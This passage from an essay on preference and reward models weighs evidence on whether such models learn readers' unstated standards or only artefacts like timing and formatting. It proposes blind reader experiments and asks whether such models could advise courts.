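Some tests on existing data help a little. If a model had only learned the tastes of certain people, its lead should shrink for people outside the training data. On a maths forum where users award bounties for answers, the lead was 0.029 for users in the training data and 0.032 for others, so individual taste doesn't explain the lead.

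Tests on later years are harder to interpret. A full model trained on jokes up to 2018 led the criteria model by only 0.007 on jokes from 2019 and 2020, whereas one trained on all years led by 0.060. For decisions to accept papers at a machine learning conference, the lead hardly changed (0.144 against 0.156). The lead on jokes may have shrunk because it depended on a temporary artefact, or because people's sense of humour changed.

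More votes from the same website won't settle the matter. Spangher and colleagues looked at prompts where the two models picked different stories and one of them picked a story that readers had chosen. That model was the full model about 60% of the time. But those votes came from the same website as the training data, so timing could have affected both.

Researchers could get better evidence by showing new readers the pairs of stories on which the models disagree, in random order and without the votes. These readers would choose the full model's pick about half the time if its lead came only from timing, but might choose it about 60% of the time if the model had learned what readers value. With roughly 200 pairs, each judged by a different reader, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

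A preference that survives this test could still be a shared bias, such as a liking for short paragraphs. To check, researchers could change only the paragraph breaks and ask the readers to choose again. If the choices change, the breaks influence the verdict, and researchers can ask the readers whether they stand by that influence. If they do, they have made an unspoken standard explicit. Otherwise, they consider the influence extraneous. Some readers won't be able to say, and the method works only for cues that somebody has thought of.

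For courts, a similar experiment could give qualified judges the same file with different respondent states, as far as national law allows. If their decisions changed with the state's name, its reputation would be influencing them directly. If their decisions stayed the same, the state probably predicts rulings because it correlates with facts that a file may leave out. Researchers would have to write the files themselves or use the parties' documents, because the way published judgments describe the facts can also reveal the result.

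Even good evidence of unspoken judgment would count for less in court than elsewhere. Someone who prefers one story or chatbot answer to another doesn't have to explain why, and a reward model is meant to predict that preference. But a court has to give reasons that the losing side can contest, so a model that advised judges couldn't rely on a standard that nobody can state.
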